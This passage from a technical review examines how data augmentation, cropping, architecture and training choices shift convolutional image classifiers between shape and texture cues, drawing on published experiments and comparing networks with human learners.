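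A second comparison, by Qiu and colleagues, gave bigger gaps. They split the alterations used in AugMix, an augmentation method that mixes several random alterations of a picture, into two groups. They trained one network with changes of colour and contrast, which disturb the surface, and another with rotations, shifts and shears, which disturb the form. On motion blur, the network trained with rotations, shifts and shears scored 66.9%, compared with 50.9% for the other. On photographs with reduced contrast, the network trained with colour and contrast changes scored higher, 68.9% to 45.1%. The full AugMix had the best average, 61.5%, compared with 58.1% and 55.4% for the two halves.

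The contrast result suggests a simpler explanation than shape or texture. The network that handled low contrast was the one trained with random contrast changes, so a network may handle damage best when it resembles the alterations used in training. Qiu and colleagues raise this possibility for their first pair of networks, though they prefer the explanation that blur destroys more shape than texture. Their "texture" pictures are also not pure texture, since the larger shuffled squares can contain a whole ear or wheel.

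Which cue is more useful also depends on the object. When Qiu and colleagues trained networks only on the contour pictures or only on the shuffled ones, accuracy on animals was 69% with contours and 74% with shuffled squares. For artefacts, it was 71% with contours and 62% with shuffled squares. On damaged versions of the pictures, the gap for artefacts widened to 34% against 19%, while shuffled squares were still slightly better for animals (28% against 25%). This makes sense, since a chair needs a certain form to be a chair, while a horse and a zebra have much the same outline. An overall preference for shape would improve accuracy on the artefacts in this dataset and reduce it somewhat on the animals.

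Researchers disagree about which kinds of image corruption a shape-biased network handles well. Geirhos and colleagues found that training on stylized pictures alone cut the error on Gaussian noise from 79.8 to 71.2 but raised it on defocus blur from 74.7 to 88.8, which matches Qiu and colleagues' findings. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports nearly the reverse for noise. Across networks trained with various augmentations, a higher shape bias usually went with better results on pictures in unfamiliar styles and worse results on a group of test sets labelled "Noise". If two ways of raising shape bias have opposite effects on noise, shape bias itself probably does not determine the outcome.

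### Forty-eight versions of ResNet-50

All of these experiments compare a handful of networks trained for the purpose. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) collected 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. Some were trained with ordinary augmentation, some with stylized pictures, and others with newer training recipes. A large group had adversarial training, which adds tiny changes to each training picture, chosen to make the network misclassify it. Earlier studies had often compared networks of different designs, and design itself affects robustness. Many of the correlations reported earlier disappeared when Gavrikov and Keuper held the design fixed.

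They tested all 48 networks on ordinary photographs, damaged or unusually difficult photographs, sketches, cartoons, stylized pictures, and adversarial attacks. The only consistent pattern across all the networks was that those with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs. Among the networks without adversarial training, the only correlation on the other tests was a moderate one between shape bias and accuracy on sketches, cartoons and stylized pictures. This is not surprising, because sketches leave out surface texture.

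Among the adversarially trained networks, by contrast, results improved with shape bias up to a point and then got worse. On sketches and adversarial attacks, the best of them had a shape bias of around 50%. A study of these networks alone could therefore report a relationship that doesn't hold for networks in general.

Gavrikov and Keuper say that their collection can neither prove nor exclude a causal effect. The 48 networks differ in many ways besides shape bias, and the other effects of their training could hide a real but modest benefit. The collection does show that a network's shape bias is not a general predictor of its robustness, although many people had come to treat it as one after 2018.

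### Shape features the network already had

Another experiment by Mummadi and colleagues bears on what stylized training changes inside a network. Their networks contain normalization layers, which bring each filter's responses to a standard mean and spread, then multiply them by one learned number and add another. These two numbers adjust the strength of the filter's output. The team took a network trained on ordinary photographs, froze all its filters, and retrained only these numbers on stylized pictures.

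Retraining only the factors that scale each filter's output on stylized images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 on 400 cue-conflict images. A network whose filters had also trained on stylized images gave 144. Texture answers could be counted on only 100 of the images, where they fell from 39 to 13. Retraining the scaling factors on blurred photographs, again without changing the filters, raised accuracy on blurred photographs from 43.0% to 77.3%. This result does not test robustness to unfamiliar damage, since the network had now trained on blur.

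The ordinary network must therefore already have had filters that respond to shape, but given them little weight. Baker and colleagues had left open the possibility that a network represents more shape than its answers reveal. That seems true of these networks, at least for whatever kind of shape the cue-conflict images measure. Most of the shift that Stylized-ImageNet produces can come from giving more weight to features the network had already learned from photographs.

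## Crops, colour, blur and noise: ordinary augmentation moves the bias

Hermann and colleagues found that changing the colour, blur and noise of training images shifts networks towards shape, though less than training on stylized photographs does. These changes are much closer to what people encounter in everyday vision, so the shift is not limited to one unusual training set. Hermann and colleagues also found that random-crop augmentation, which nearly everyone was already using, pushes networks towards texture. Some of the texture bias that Geirhos and colleagues measured therefore probably came from a routine step in the training code.

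### Networks can learn to name either cue

Hermann and colleagues tested whether convolutional networks learn texture more easily than shape, whatever pictures they train on. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures whose shape and texture conflict, with shape as the right answer in some runs and texture in others. They repeated the training with 5% to 100% of the pictures. If texture were inherently easier, the networks would learn it from fewer pictures or in fewer passes through them.

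The team used three sets of pictures because each represents a different idea of texture and none is satisfactory by itself. The first was the 1,200 cue-conflict images. The second was 90,250 pictures from ImageNet-C, with the object as the "shape" and the kind of damage (such as fog, snow or motion blur) as the "texture". It covered 19 object classes and 19 kinds of damage. The third was 3,250 pictures of Navon's large letters made of smaller letters, covering every pair of different letters in five positions.

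Both networks could learn to classify by shape. The letters give the fairest comparison between the cues because both tasks use the same 26 figures at different sizes, and a perfect classifier would score equally well on both. In the cue-conflict images, style transfer may have left one cue fainter than the other, and nobody knows what a perfect classifier would score on either. On the letters, both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so from fewer pictures and with less training.

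Hermann and colleagues report in an appendix that a BagNet limited to patches of 17 by 17 pixels did worse on shape than on texture, both with the letters and with the cue-conflict images. The test can therefore detect a design that favours texture, which makes the result for the two ordinary networks more convincing.

Hermann and colleagues conclude that the bias seems to come from training on ImageNet rather than from the networks' design. The control experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, because only one cue predicted the label in each run, whereas both usually do in ImageNet photographs. A network that can learn either cue when only one is predictive might still favour texture when both are.

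### What a crop does to an outline

On each pass, the standard cropping program picks a region that covers 8% to 100% of the photograph, about half on average, and is 0.75 to 1.33 times as wide as it is high. If a cat fills the middle of the picture, its visible outline changes from pass to pass, but nearly every crop contains fur. Hermann and colleagues suspected that this makes shape a less reliable guide to the label than texture.

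They tested the idea by training four networks with random crops and again with centre crops, which always take the same central region.

| Network | Crop | Shape bias (%) | Shape match (%) | Texture match (%) | ImageNet top-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Random | 28.2 | 16.4 | 41.8 | 56.4 |
| AlexNet | Centre | 37.5 | 19.3 | 32.1 | 50.7 |
| VGG-16 | Random | 11.2 | 7.6 | 60.1 | 71.8 |
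| VGG-16 | Centre | 15.8 | 10.7 | 57.1 | 62.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Random | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Centre | 28.4 | 16.3 | 41.1 | 70.7 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Random | 23.1 | 15.1 | 50.2 | 80.3 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Centre | 27.9 | 19.8 | 51.2 | 77.3 |

Training with centre crops instead of random crops raised the shape bias of all four networks by between 4.6 and 9.3 points, though all four still favoured texture. Shape match rose in every network, so the change wasn't only due to fewer texture answers. In Inception-ResNet v2, texture match also rose slightly. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 3.0 to 9.3 points, as expected, since random crops make memorising harder.

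The centre-crop version of Inception-ResNet v2 had a higher shape bias than the random-crop version throughout training. The difference therefore did not arise only because the best centre-crop network came sooner, after 58 passes through the training set rather than 122. The team also trained ResNet-50 with the smallest allowed crop set to 16%, 32%, 48% and 64% of the photograph instead of 8%. As the minimum rose, shape bias rose and accuracy fell. This steady change is better evidence for the cropping explanation than a comparison of two settings.

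The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In an earlier version of the paper, which used different code for ResNet-50, centre crops raised the model's shape bias by only 4.2 points, from 21.7% to 25.9%, compared with 8.9 points in the table. AlexNet's score also depends heavily on the implementation. Geirhos and colleagues first reported 42.9% for a version in the software package Caffe, and later 25.3% for one in PyTorch. That gap is almost twice the effect of cropping on AlexNet in the table. The PyTorch version used standard random crops, which may account for part of the gap.

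### Colour, blur and noise

Most photographs in large image datasets show well-lit scenes, while people see the same objects in much more varied light. Hermann and colleagues thought that more varied images might lead a network to rely more on shape. They trained ResNet-50 with one augmentation at a time, applied to a random half of the images.

Colour distortion shifts the colours and sometimes removes them. Gaussian blur smears fine detail, and Gaussian noise adds random speckle. A Sobel filter reduces the picture to its edges, cutout blanks out a square, and rotation turns the picture by a multiple of 90 degrees. The table gives results with random and centre crops.

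| Added alteration | Shape bias, random crops (%) | Top-1, random crops (%) | Shape bias, centre crops (%) | Top-1, centre crops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 76.6 | 25.2 | 69.7 |
| Rotation | 19.4 | 75.7 | 19.1 | 70.7 |
| Cutout | 21.4 | 76.9 | 20.3 | 71.5 |
| Sobel filter | 24.8 | 71.2 | 25.1 | 52.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 25.2 | 75.8 | 29.6 | 68.6 |
| Colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 | 33.3 | 69.9 |
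| Gaussian noise | 30.7 | 75.6 | 42.2 | 67.7 |

The 30.7% for noise with random crops may be a copying error. The published paper gives the same shape bias (30.7%), shape match (17.2%) and texture match (38.8%) for a network trained with colour distortion and blur together. Only the ImageNet accuracy differs, at 75.6% for noise and 76.8% for the combination. The match could be chance, but that would be quite a coincidence, and the version of the paper with appendices has the same two entries. It's safer not to draw conclusions from either entry. The centre-crop results don't have this problem, and in them noise had by far the largest effect, 17 points.

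Some augmentations reduce a network's shape bias. In networks trained on centre crops, rotation and cutout each lowered it by 5 to 6 points, even though both improved accuracy. Cutout may weaken the outline as a cue because, like a crop, it hides part of the object.

With random crops, the Sobel filter cut texture match from 48.4% to 38.9% but raised shape match only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Most of its apparent gain in shape bias therefore comes from the drop in texture matches. With centre crops, the filter did not change shape bias, although Hermann and colleagues list it among the alterations that reduce texture bias with those crops too.

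### From 19.5% to 62.2%

The team then combined the alterations that had worked, adding them one at a time. The last two columns give accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes, and on stylized versions of the ImageNet test pictures.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias (%) | Shape match (%) | Texture match (%) | ImageNet top-1 (%) | Sketches top-1 (%) | Stylized top-1 (%) |
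|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 | 22.4 | 7.7 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 | 28.1 | 9.9 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 | 29.0 | 11.1 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 | 29.8 | 12.6 |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 | 14.5 |
| + alterations applied more often | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 | 30.4 | 15.1 |
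| + training three times as long | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 | 30.5 | 14.9 |

The last two networks classified images by shape more often than by texture, without any training on stylized images. The final score of 62.2% is well below the 81% reached by training on Stylized-ImageNet and the 95.9% that people scored.

The final network recognised many more shapes. Its shape match more than tripled, from 11.7% to 38.3%, while its texture match fell by about half, from 48.4% to 23.3%. On the 1,200 cue-conflict images, that is roughly 320 more shape answers and 300 fewer texture answers. The share of images on which the network named neither cue stayed just under 40%.

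Restricting the crops made the largest single difference, 12.6 points. But the team added the alterations in only one order, and larger crops might have made less (or more) difference if they had come first. The final 7 points could come from the extra training, from the alterations, or from both, because no network in the series trained three times as long with random crops only.

Accuracy on sketches didn't follow shape bias closely. Colour distortion alone raised it by 5.7 points, to 28.1%, in a network that still strongly favoured texture. When shape bias later rose from 36.1% to 62.2%, accuracy on sketches rose by only another 0.7 points. This is probably because sketches have little colour, so a network gains a lot when it stops depending on colour and less from whatever else the cue-conflict score measures.

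### The cost in ImageNet accuracy

Over the whole series, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Colour distortion, blur and noise raised the shape bias by 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The last three steps raised the shape bias by another 26.1 points and lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, most of the total loss. Hermann and colleagues describe a general trade-off between shape bias and ImageNet accuracy, and they found a similar one when training on Stylized-ImageNet.

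Hermann and colleagues found a similar trade-off without changing the pictures. In an appendix, they vary the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Using 1,000 photographs from each of 16 categories, they got the highest shape match at the highest learning rate that still trained reliably, and the highest texture match at the lowest rate. They guess that large steps make training noisier, which has an effect a bit like adding noise to the pictures. They didn't test this, but the result means that two networks trained on identical pictures with identical augmentation can still differ in shape bias.

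Accuracy also fell as shape bias rose among the 48 versions of ResNet-50 that Gavrikov and Keuper collected. The network with the original training had a shape bias of 21%. One network with a modern training recipe had 13%, the lowest in the collection. Another had 17% and did best on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers. Gavrikov and Keuper wonder whether a strongly shape-biased network can do well on ImageNet without extra data.

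However, the trade-off may depend on the test. Kim and colleagues compared 32 ResNet-50s trained with different strategies. They found that networks with a stronger texture preference were more accurate on the cue-conflict images, while those with a stronger shape preference were more accurate on a new set of pictures that present shape and texture separately.

On both tests, networks trained on pictures with distorted texture favoured shape more than a baseline trained with random crops only, and so did networks trained on blended or partly masked pictures. Kim and colleagues expected these shifts and count them as evidence that their test pictures work, so the results support the augmentation finding less strongly than an independent test would. Training also matters when the test has no conflicting cues. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards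 texture*, scrambled local shape and found that an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy and one trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, though that recipe changed more than the augmentation.

### Is it the labels?

ImageNet's labels, with their many dog breeds, could also be responsible. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared ordinary training with four self-supervised methods, which learn from pictures without labels:

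- Rotation turns each picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to work out which.
- Exemplar trains the network to give similar internal responses to altered copies of the same photograph.
- BigBiGAN trains one network to generate pictures and another to turn pictures into numerical codes.
- SimCLR also matches altered copies of one photograph, using random crops, colour distortion and blur, and contrasts them with copies of other photographs.

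After this training, the team froze the filters and trained only a new final stage on the ImageNet labels, so each network could name objects. Shape bias for ResNet-50 was 14.4% with exemplar, 31.9% with BigBiGAN, 32.3% with rotation and 37.0% with SimCLR, compared with 21.9% when the whole network was trained on labels from the start. Training the filters without labels therefore doesn't reliably remove the texture bias, and exemplar made it worse.

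SimCLR's augmentation and training schedule are enough to explain why its shape bias is higher than that of ordinary training, without any contribution from its objective (the quantity that training tries to improve). A ResNet-50 trained on labels with the same augmentation and schedule had a shape bias of 40.4%, slightly higher than SimCLR's own. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the augmentation from that of the schedule, which was long, at 1,000 passes.

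That labelled network is also an exception to the trade-off. It reached 76.3% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly above the ordinary labelled network's 75.8%, with nearly twice the shape bias. Its shape match was 23.1%, against 13.5%. The accuracy comparison is rough because the two networks came from different training code, but a moderate shift towards shape doesn't seem to require a loss of accuracy if training goes on long enough.

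Rotation probably has an effect of its own. Fur looks much the same at any angle, so it gives little help in working out how far a picture has been turned. In ResNet-50, however, rotation training mainly reduced texture match, from 48.2% to 29.8%, while shape match rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%. It also left the network with only 44.4% accuracy. AlexNet's shape match rose more, from 17.5% to 21.6%, and its shape bias reached 47.0%, the highest of any self-supervised network in the comparison.

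### Shape information before the final answer

Hermann and colleagues measured how much information about shape a texture-biased network contains. They froze an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 that had been trained on ImageNet with centre crops, and recorded the responses in a given layer to the cue-conflict images. They then trained one linear classifier to identify the shape from those responses and another to identify the texture. A linear classifier scores each category by a weighted sum of its inputs. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

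Using the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifier identified the shape correctly 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time. For the same layer of ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. So shape was easier to decode than texture from AlexNet, even though AlexNet's own predictions matched the texture more often than the shape.

Shape became harder to decode closer to the output. In AlexNet, this happened across the fully connected layers, where every unit takes input from the whole previous layer, while texture became easier to decode. In ResNet-50, it happened at the pooling step, which averages each filter's responses over all positions in the picture. Hermann and colleagues suggest that these final stages remove shape information. Averaging causes at least some of that loss in ResNet-50, because it doesn't record where in the picture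 a response occurred.

The linear classifier was trained on shape labels, so it could use any helpful traces of shape and ignore everything else. Hermann and colleagues also ran a test without such training, reported in the appendix. For each cue-conflict image, they found the five other images with the most similar responses in a late layer, excluding those made from the same source pictures, and took a vote among their labels. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the vote matched only the texture for 60.5% of the images and only the shape for 4.3%. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the split was far more even, at 12.6% for texture and 10.2% for shape, but the vote matched neither for three-quarters of the images.

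The high decoding scores for ResNet-50 don't mean that it groups pictures by shape. Much of the shape information is present before the pooling step, but near the output, the images the network represents most similarly tend to share a texture. The decoding test also used only networks trained with centre crops. These have a somewhat higher shape bias than standard networks trained with random crops, which might therefore score lower for shape. The difference is unlikely to be large, because Mummadi and colleagues found that rescaling an ordinary network's existing filters doubled its shape answers.

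## Why augmentation decides which cue a network uses

Colour distortion, blur and noise push networks towards shape, and random crops push them towards texture. Both effects make sense given what training with augmentation minimises:

minimise over f: E_(x,y) E_t [ loss( f(t(x)), y ) ]

Here x is a photograph, y is its label, t is a randomly drawn alteration and f is the network. Each E is an average, one over the labelled photographs and one over the alterations. The loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right label, so it is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 2.30 when it is 10%.

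The alteration t changes the image x but never the label y. Keeping the label treats whatever t changes as irrelevant to the class, and nothing in the training corrects this assumption if it is wrong.

This objective encourages invariance but doesn't guarantee it. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) cites a 2019 experiment by Azulay and Weiss in which networks trained with extensive shifting and rescaling were still sensitive to single-pixel changes, at least on images unlike those in the training set.

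The objective also covers only the altered pictures, so it doesn't determine how the network will represent ordinary ones. In *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, He, Williams and Harvey (2026) trained networks on small photographs with different augmentations and compared how the networks responded to 10,000 unaltered test pictures. Different augmentations moved the responses in different directions. Weak augmentation changed them about as much as a new set of random starting weights did, and strong augmentation changed them more. The study shows that augmentation also affects how networks respond to unaltered photographs, but it doesn't identify which cues they used.

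### An illustration with two cues

A toy example with invented probabilities shows how augmentation can switch a network from one cue to the other. Each picture shows either a cat or an elephant, with equal probability, and has two cues, texture and shape. Each cue points to one of the animals and is right with probability p. The cues' errors are independent.

If texture is right 95% of the time and points to "elephant", an elephant is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely as a cat. If shape is right 90% of the time and points to "cat", a cat is 9 times as likely as an elephant. Independent pieces of evidence multiply, so together they favour the elephant by 19 to 9. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives each cue a weight of

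ln( p / (1 − p) )

and the cue with the larger weight wins a conflict.

| Training pictures | Texture: reliability (weight) | Shape: reliability (weight) | Winner in a conflict | Chance that the winner is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95% (2.94) | 90% (2.20) | Texture | 68% |
| Recoloured, with noise | 80% (1.39) | 90% (2.20) | Shape | 69% |
| Recoloured, with noise and heavy cropping | 80% (1.39) | 75% (1.10) | Texture | 57% |

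The network uses shape in the second row because texture has become less reliable, although shape is no more reliable than before. Heavy cropping then hides so much of the outline that the network returns to texture, even though texture has not become more reliable.

The example also suggests why a shift towards shape might reduce accuracy. Texture still indicates the correct class in 95% of unaltered photographs, but a network that learned from the recoloured pictures to follow shape would classify only 90% of the unaltered ones correctly. This may partly explain the trade-off that Hermann and colleagues found between shape bias and ImageNet accuracy.

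A real network uses thousands of cues, which vary in strength from picture to picture and often become unreliable together, as when bad light obscures both the fur and the outline. Its reliance on each cue should therefore change gradually rather than abruptly. The example also assumes that the network weights each cue by its reliability, and this assumption is the weakest part of the argument.

### Content and style

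Augmentation has even more influence when a network trains without labels, because the network learns mainly from what two altered copies of a photograph have in common. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proved what such a network should learn under ideal conditions.

They suppose that a set of hidden variables, such as an object's class, position and colour, determines each picture. These variables form two blocks. Augmentation never changes the block called content, c, but can change the block called style, s. The proof needs three further assumptions:

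- A smooth function turns the hidden variables into the picture, and one can recover all the variables exactly from the picture.
- The variables are continuous, and almost every combination of values is possible.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and can then take any value in some range.

Content may influence style. For example, an animal that is an elephant is likely to have grey skin. Most earlier proofs of this sort required all the hidden variables to be independent.

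The network, called an encoder and written g, has as many outputs as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1. It minimises

E ‖ g(x) − g(x̃) ‖² − H( g(x) )

where x̃ is the altered copy of x, and H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the outputs spread over their range. The first term is zero only if both copies get the same output. An encoder that used style would violate this for some pictures, since any style variable can change. The entropy term prevents the encoder from giving every picture the same output, and is largest when the encoder keeps all the content. The best encoder therefore computes h(c), where h is some function that one can undo. Its output contains all the information about content and nothing about style, except what content itself predicts.

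That exception can be large. In simulations, von Kügelgen and colleagues could predict content from the encoder's output with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 is perfect prediction and 0 is none). For style, R² was 0.07 when all the variables were independent but 0.80 when style depended on content. Similarly, if an encoder kept only an animal's shape, someone could still guess its fur from the output.

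The theorem applies to whatever the augmentation leaves unchanged, whether or not a person would call it content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that choosing the augmentation implicitly defines which variables are content and which are style. Texture is style if the augmentation changes surfaces but not outlines, and content if it warps outlines but not surfaces.

They also tested real augmentations on computer-drawn scenes, each showing one of seven objects, such as a teapot or a hare, under a coloured spotlight. The table shows how well they could recover each variable from the trained encoder. The class column gives the proportion of correct answers, and the other columns give R².

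| Augmentation | Object class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

As the theorem predicts, colour distortion removed most information about hue, and cropping alone removed most information about position. Cropping doesn't change an object's class, so class should count as content in every row. But with small crops alone, the encoder kept the background hue perfectly and lost object class, for which accuracy was 0.14, the same as guessing among seven objects. Two crops of one scene share a background colour, and matching that colour was apparently enough. The encoder had eight outputs, enough to represent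 object class as well.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues call such features shortcuts. They note that the theorem describes the best possible encoder trained on unlimited data, an ideal that real training doesn't reach. They also conclude that crops and colour distortion together isolate class as the only content variable. The table doesn't support that conclusion, because the spotlight's position could still be recovered with an R² of 0.93.

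Heavy cropping also breaks the first assumption, because the shape of a cat's ears can't be recovered from a crop of its flank. The theorem therefore doesn't directly explain why cropping weakens global shape as a cue, and the cue-reliability argument explains this better.

### When an easy feature beats a reliable one

The encoder that kept only the background hue discarded a variable that was just as stable under cropping. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied which features networks use in such cases, with pictures whose statistics they controlled completely. Each picture showed one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colours. In some training sets, two of the three features predicted the label perfectly, so neither was a more reliable cue than the other.

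Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. One feature still ended up much easier to decode than the other. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The same order appeared in the upper layers of untrained networks. Training sometimes made the less decodable feature harder to decode than it had been at the start.

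In another experiment, an easy feature competed with a harder but more reliable one. The inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. A single weighted sum could extract the easy feature from the first half, but not the hard feature from the second half. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time and the hard one 90%, a small network still relied more on the easy one. By the formula in the toy example, it should have relied more on the hard one (2.20 versus 1.39).

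Shape was easier to learn than texture in these pictures, so the results don't show that texture is generally easier for networks to learn. Hermann and Lampinen didn't crop their training pictures, and their textures were synthetic. ImageNet's textures may be easier to learn, more reliable, or both, and this experiment can't show which.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's predictivity (how well it predicts the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). It includes a theoretical argument that a nonlinear network with one hidden layer will favour available features over more predictive ones, while a linear network won't. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) extends measurement of both from synthetic to realistic datasets. It measures availability with the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a training step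 on one example changes the network's output on another. The network learns features fastest when they line up with the strongest patterns in this table.

### Augmentation also changes what is easy

Shen and colleagues argue that augmentation works largely by making features easier or harder to learn. Their example is a network learning to detect cows, which are usually photographed on grass. Apart from its colour, grass is mostly fine texture, so blurring the pictures obscures the grass much more than the cow. The network then gets more of its training signal from the cow.

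In an experiment on small photographs, a misleading feature was moved at random by up to two pixels on each pass through the training set, while all the other pixels were left alone. This significantly improved accuracy on test pictures. Moving the feature presumably left it just as predictive of the training labels, so accuracy probably improved because the feature had become harder to learn. If so, blur and noise could make a network rely less on texture even when enough texture remains to identify the class.

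In one mathematical model, augmentation can help a network learn rare features. If most cows in the training pictures face right, the network trained without augmentation learns to recognise right-facing cows but memorises the few left-facing ones from irrelevant noise in each picture. With an augmentation that balances the features, such as mirror-flipping, it learns to recognise both. The proof covers only a two-layer network with a special activation function, trained on data with far more dimensions than examples.

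*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) contains a related theorem about classes that each have two useful features. If the augmentation sometimes shrinks one feature to less than 40% of its usual strength, the network learns both. In the toy example, however, the network favors one cue over the other. The theorem may be closer to practice, since networks trained with moderate augmentation give a mixture of shape and texture answers.

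### People and networks learning the same new objects

If training statistics and ease of learning determine which cue a network uses, the same might be true of people. *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) tested this by teaching people and networks the same five categories of unfamiliar objects. Each object consisted of coloured patches arranged in five bars, and the arrangement of the bars was its shape. Both the shape and a second feature identified the category. Depending on the experiment, the second feature was the position of one coloured patch, the colour of one bar, the average size of the patches or the colour of the whole figure.

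Groups of 25 people each saw 300 training pictures for one second each and were told after every answer whether it was right. The main network, a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, was then trained on 2,000 of the new pictures. Test pictures contained both features, only one, or two that conflicted. The team also calculated how an ideal learner with no prior preferences would answer. This learner multiplies the evidence from independent cues, as in the toy example.

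When both features were perfectly reliable, the ideal learner used both. The network relied more on the non-shape feature in all four experiments. People relied on shape and learned nothing measurable about the patch position, the bar colour or the patch size. When only those features were present, people scored 20% to 24%, compared with 20% for guessing.

The team then made shape available in only 80% of the training pictures and left the other feature in all of them. The network switched almost entirely to the more reliable feature. People still relied on shape, except when the other feature was the colour of the whole figure. In that experiment, 12 of 25 people relied on shape when the cues were equally reliable, compared with 7 of 25 in a new group for whom shape was less reliable. The drop might be a response to shape's lower reliability, but the groups are too small to be sure.

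Training on Stylized-ImageNet beforehand increased the network's use of shape when shape and the other feature were equally reliable, but it didn't make the network behave like people. When the other feature was more reliable, the network relied more on that one, even with 49 of its 50 layers frozen and only the last one trained. The shape bias from stylized training therefore doesn't reliably carry over to new categories with different statistics.

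Two further experiments qualify the human result. With shape removed, people (ten per feature) reached 98.7% accuracy using the colour of the whole figure and 52.4% using patch size, but were at chance using bar colour or patch position. The network learned all four features. People remained at chance on bar colour and patch position even after the team told them which feature to use, tripled the viewing time and raised the pay. The patches were visible enough, since people in a pilot study had pointed to their positions accurately.

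In two of the four experiments, shape was competing with a feature that people couldn't learn in the time available, so their choice of shape there is little evidence of a preference. The experiment with patch size is better evidence, because people could partly learn to use patch size on its own but ignored it when shape was present. In their 2021 preprint, Malhotra and colleagues attributed people's choices to limited cognitive capacity. In the published version, they put more weight on prior biases in the abstract, but still suggest in the discussion that matching bar colours to categories overloads visual memory. On either account, people, like Hermann and Lampinen's networks, gave up a more reliable cue for one they found easier, although the cues that people find easy differ from those that networks do.

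The contrast between people and networks may also be smaller with other objects. *Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (2024) describes a study by Lee and DiCarlo in which adults learned to tell pairs of unfamiliar objects apart. Some networks with fixed early stages and a trainable final stage predicted fairly well how people's learning progressed, though they generalised less well than people did from one or a few examples.

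Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had lived all their lives in a world where shape may be the most useful cue, and may have learned to prefer it as young children. An experiment that gives adults an hour or less with coloured bars can show that they don't readily give up this preference, but not how they acquired it.

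## Does architecture, scale or language training matter as much?

Hermann and colleagues conclude that architecture has a small effect on a network's texture bias and data augmentation a much larger one. Their measurements support this for some architectures but not others. Most later comparisons are hard to use as a test because they change the architecture, training images and augmentation at once.

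### Attention and brain-inspired designs

Hermann and colleagues found that texture bias did not fall when they replaced every convolution in ResNet-50 with local attention, limited to a 7 by 7 window around each position. Convolution seems a likely cause of the bias, since each small filter responds only to a local pattern. With the same training settings, however, the attention version had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the convolutional version. Its shape match was also slightly lower (12.8% against 14.4%) and its texture match slightly higher (50.7% against 47.7%).

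This comparison is well controlled, so convolution itself is unlikely to be the cause of texture bias. It provides little evidence about vision transformers, though, because their attention covers the whole image rather than a small window.

The three published CORnet networks all preferred texture to shape when Hermann and colleagues tested them, even though they imitate the chain of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. CORnet-Z, the simplest, had a shape bias of 14.9%. CORnet-S, which matches brain and behavioural data best, had 20.3%, and CORnet-R, which has recurrent connections (loops that feed a stage's output back into the network), had 36.7%. Geirhos and colleagues also found in 2020 that CORnet-S behaved much like ResNet-50.

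Hermann and colleagues judge the three networks, taken together, to be no more shape-biased than others. This understates the shape bias of CORnet-R, which scored about as high as a ResNet-50 trained with colour distortion, blur and noise together (36.1%). However, all three networks were pretrained, so differences in training may explain part of the 22-point spread.

### Comparing the sizes of the effects

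The table compares changes of architecture with changes of augmentation, using the results of Hermann and colleagues.

| What changes | What stays the same | Shape bias (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution to local attention | ResNet-50 layout, training settings | 23.2 to 20.2 | 3.0 |
| AlexNet to VGG-16 | Random crops, training settings | 28.2 to 11.2 | 17.0 |
| AlexNet to VGG-16 | Centre crops, training settings | 37.5 to 15.8 | 21.7 |
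| Random to centre crops | ResNet-50 | 19.5 to 28.4 | 8.9 |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise added | ResNet-50 | 19.5 to 36.1 | 16.6 |
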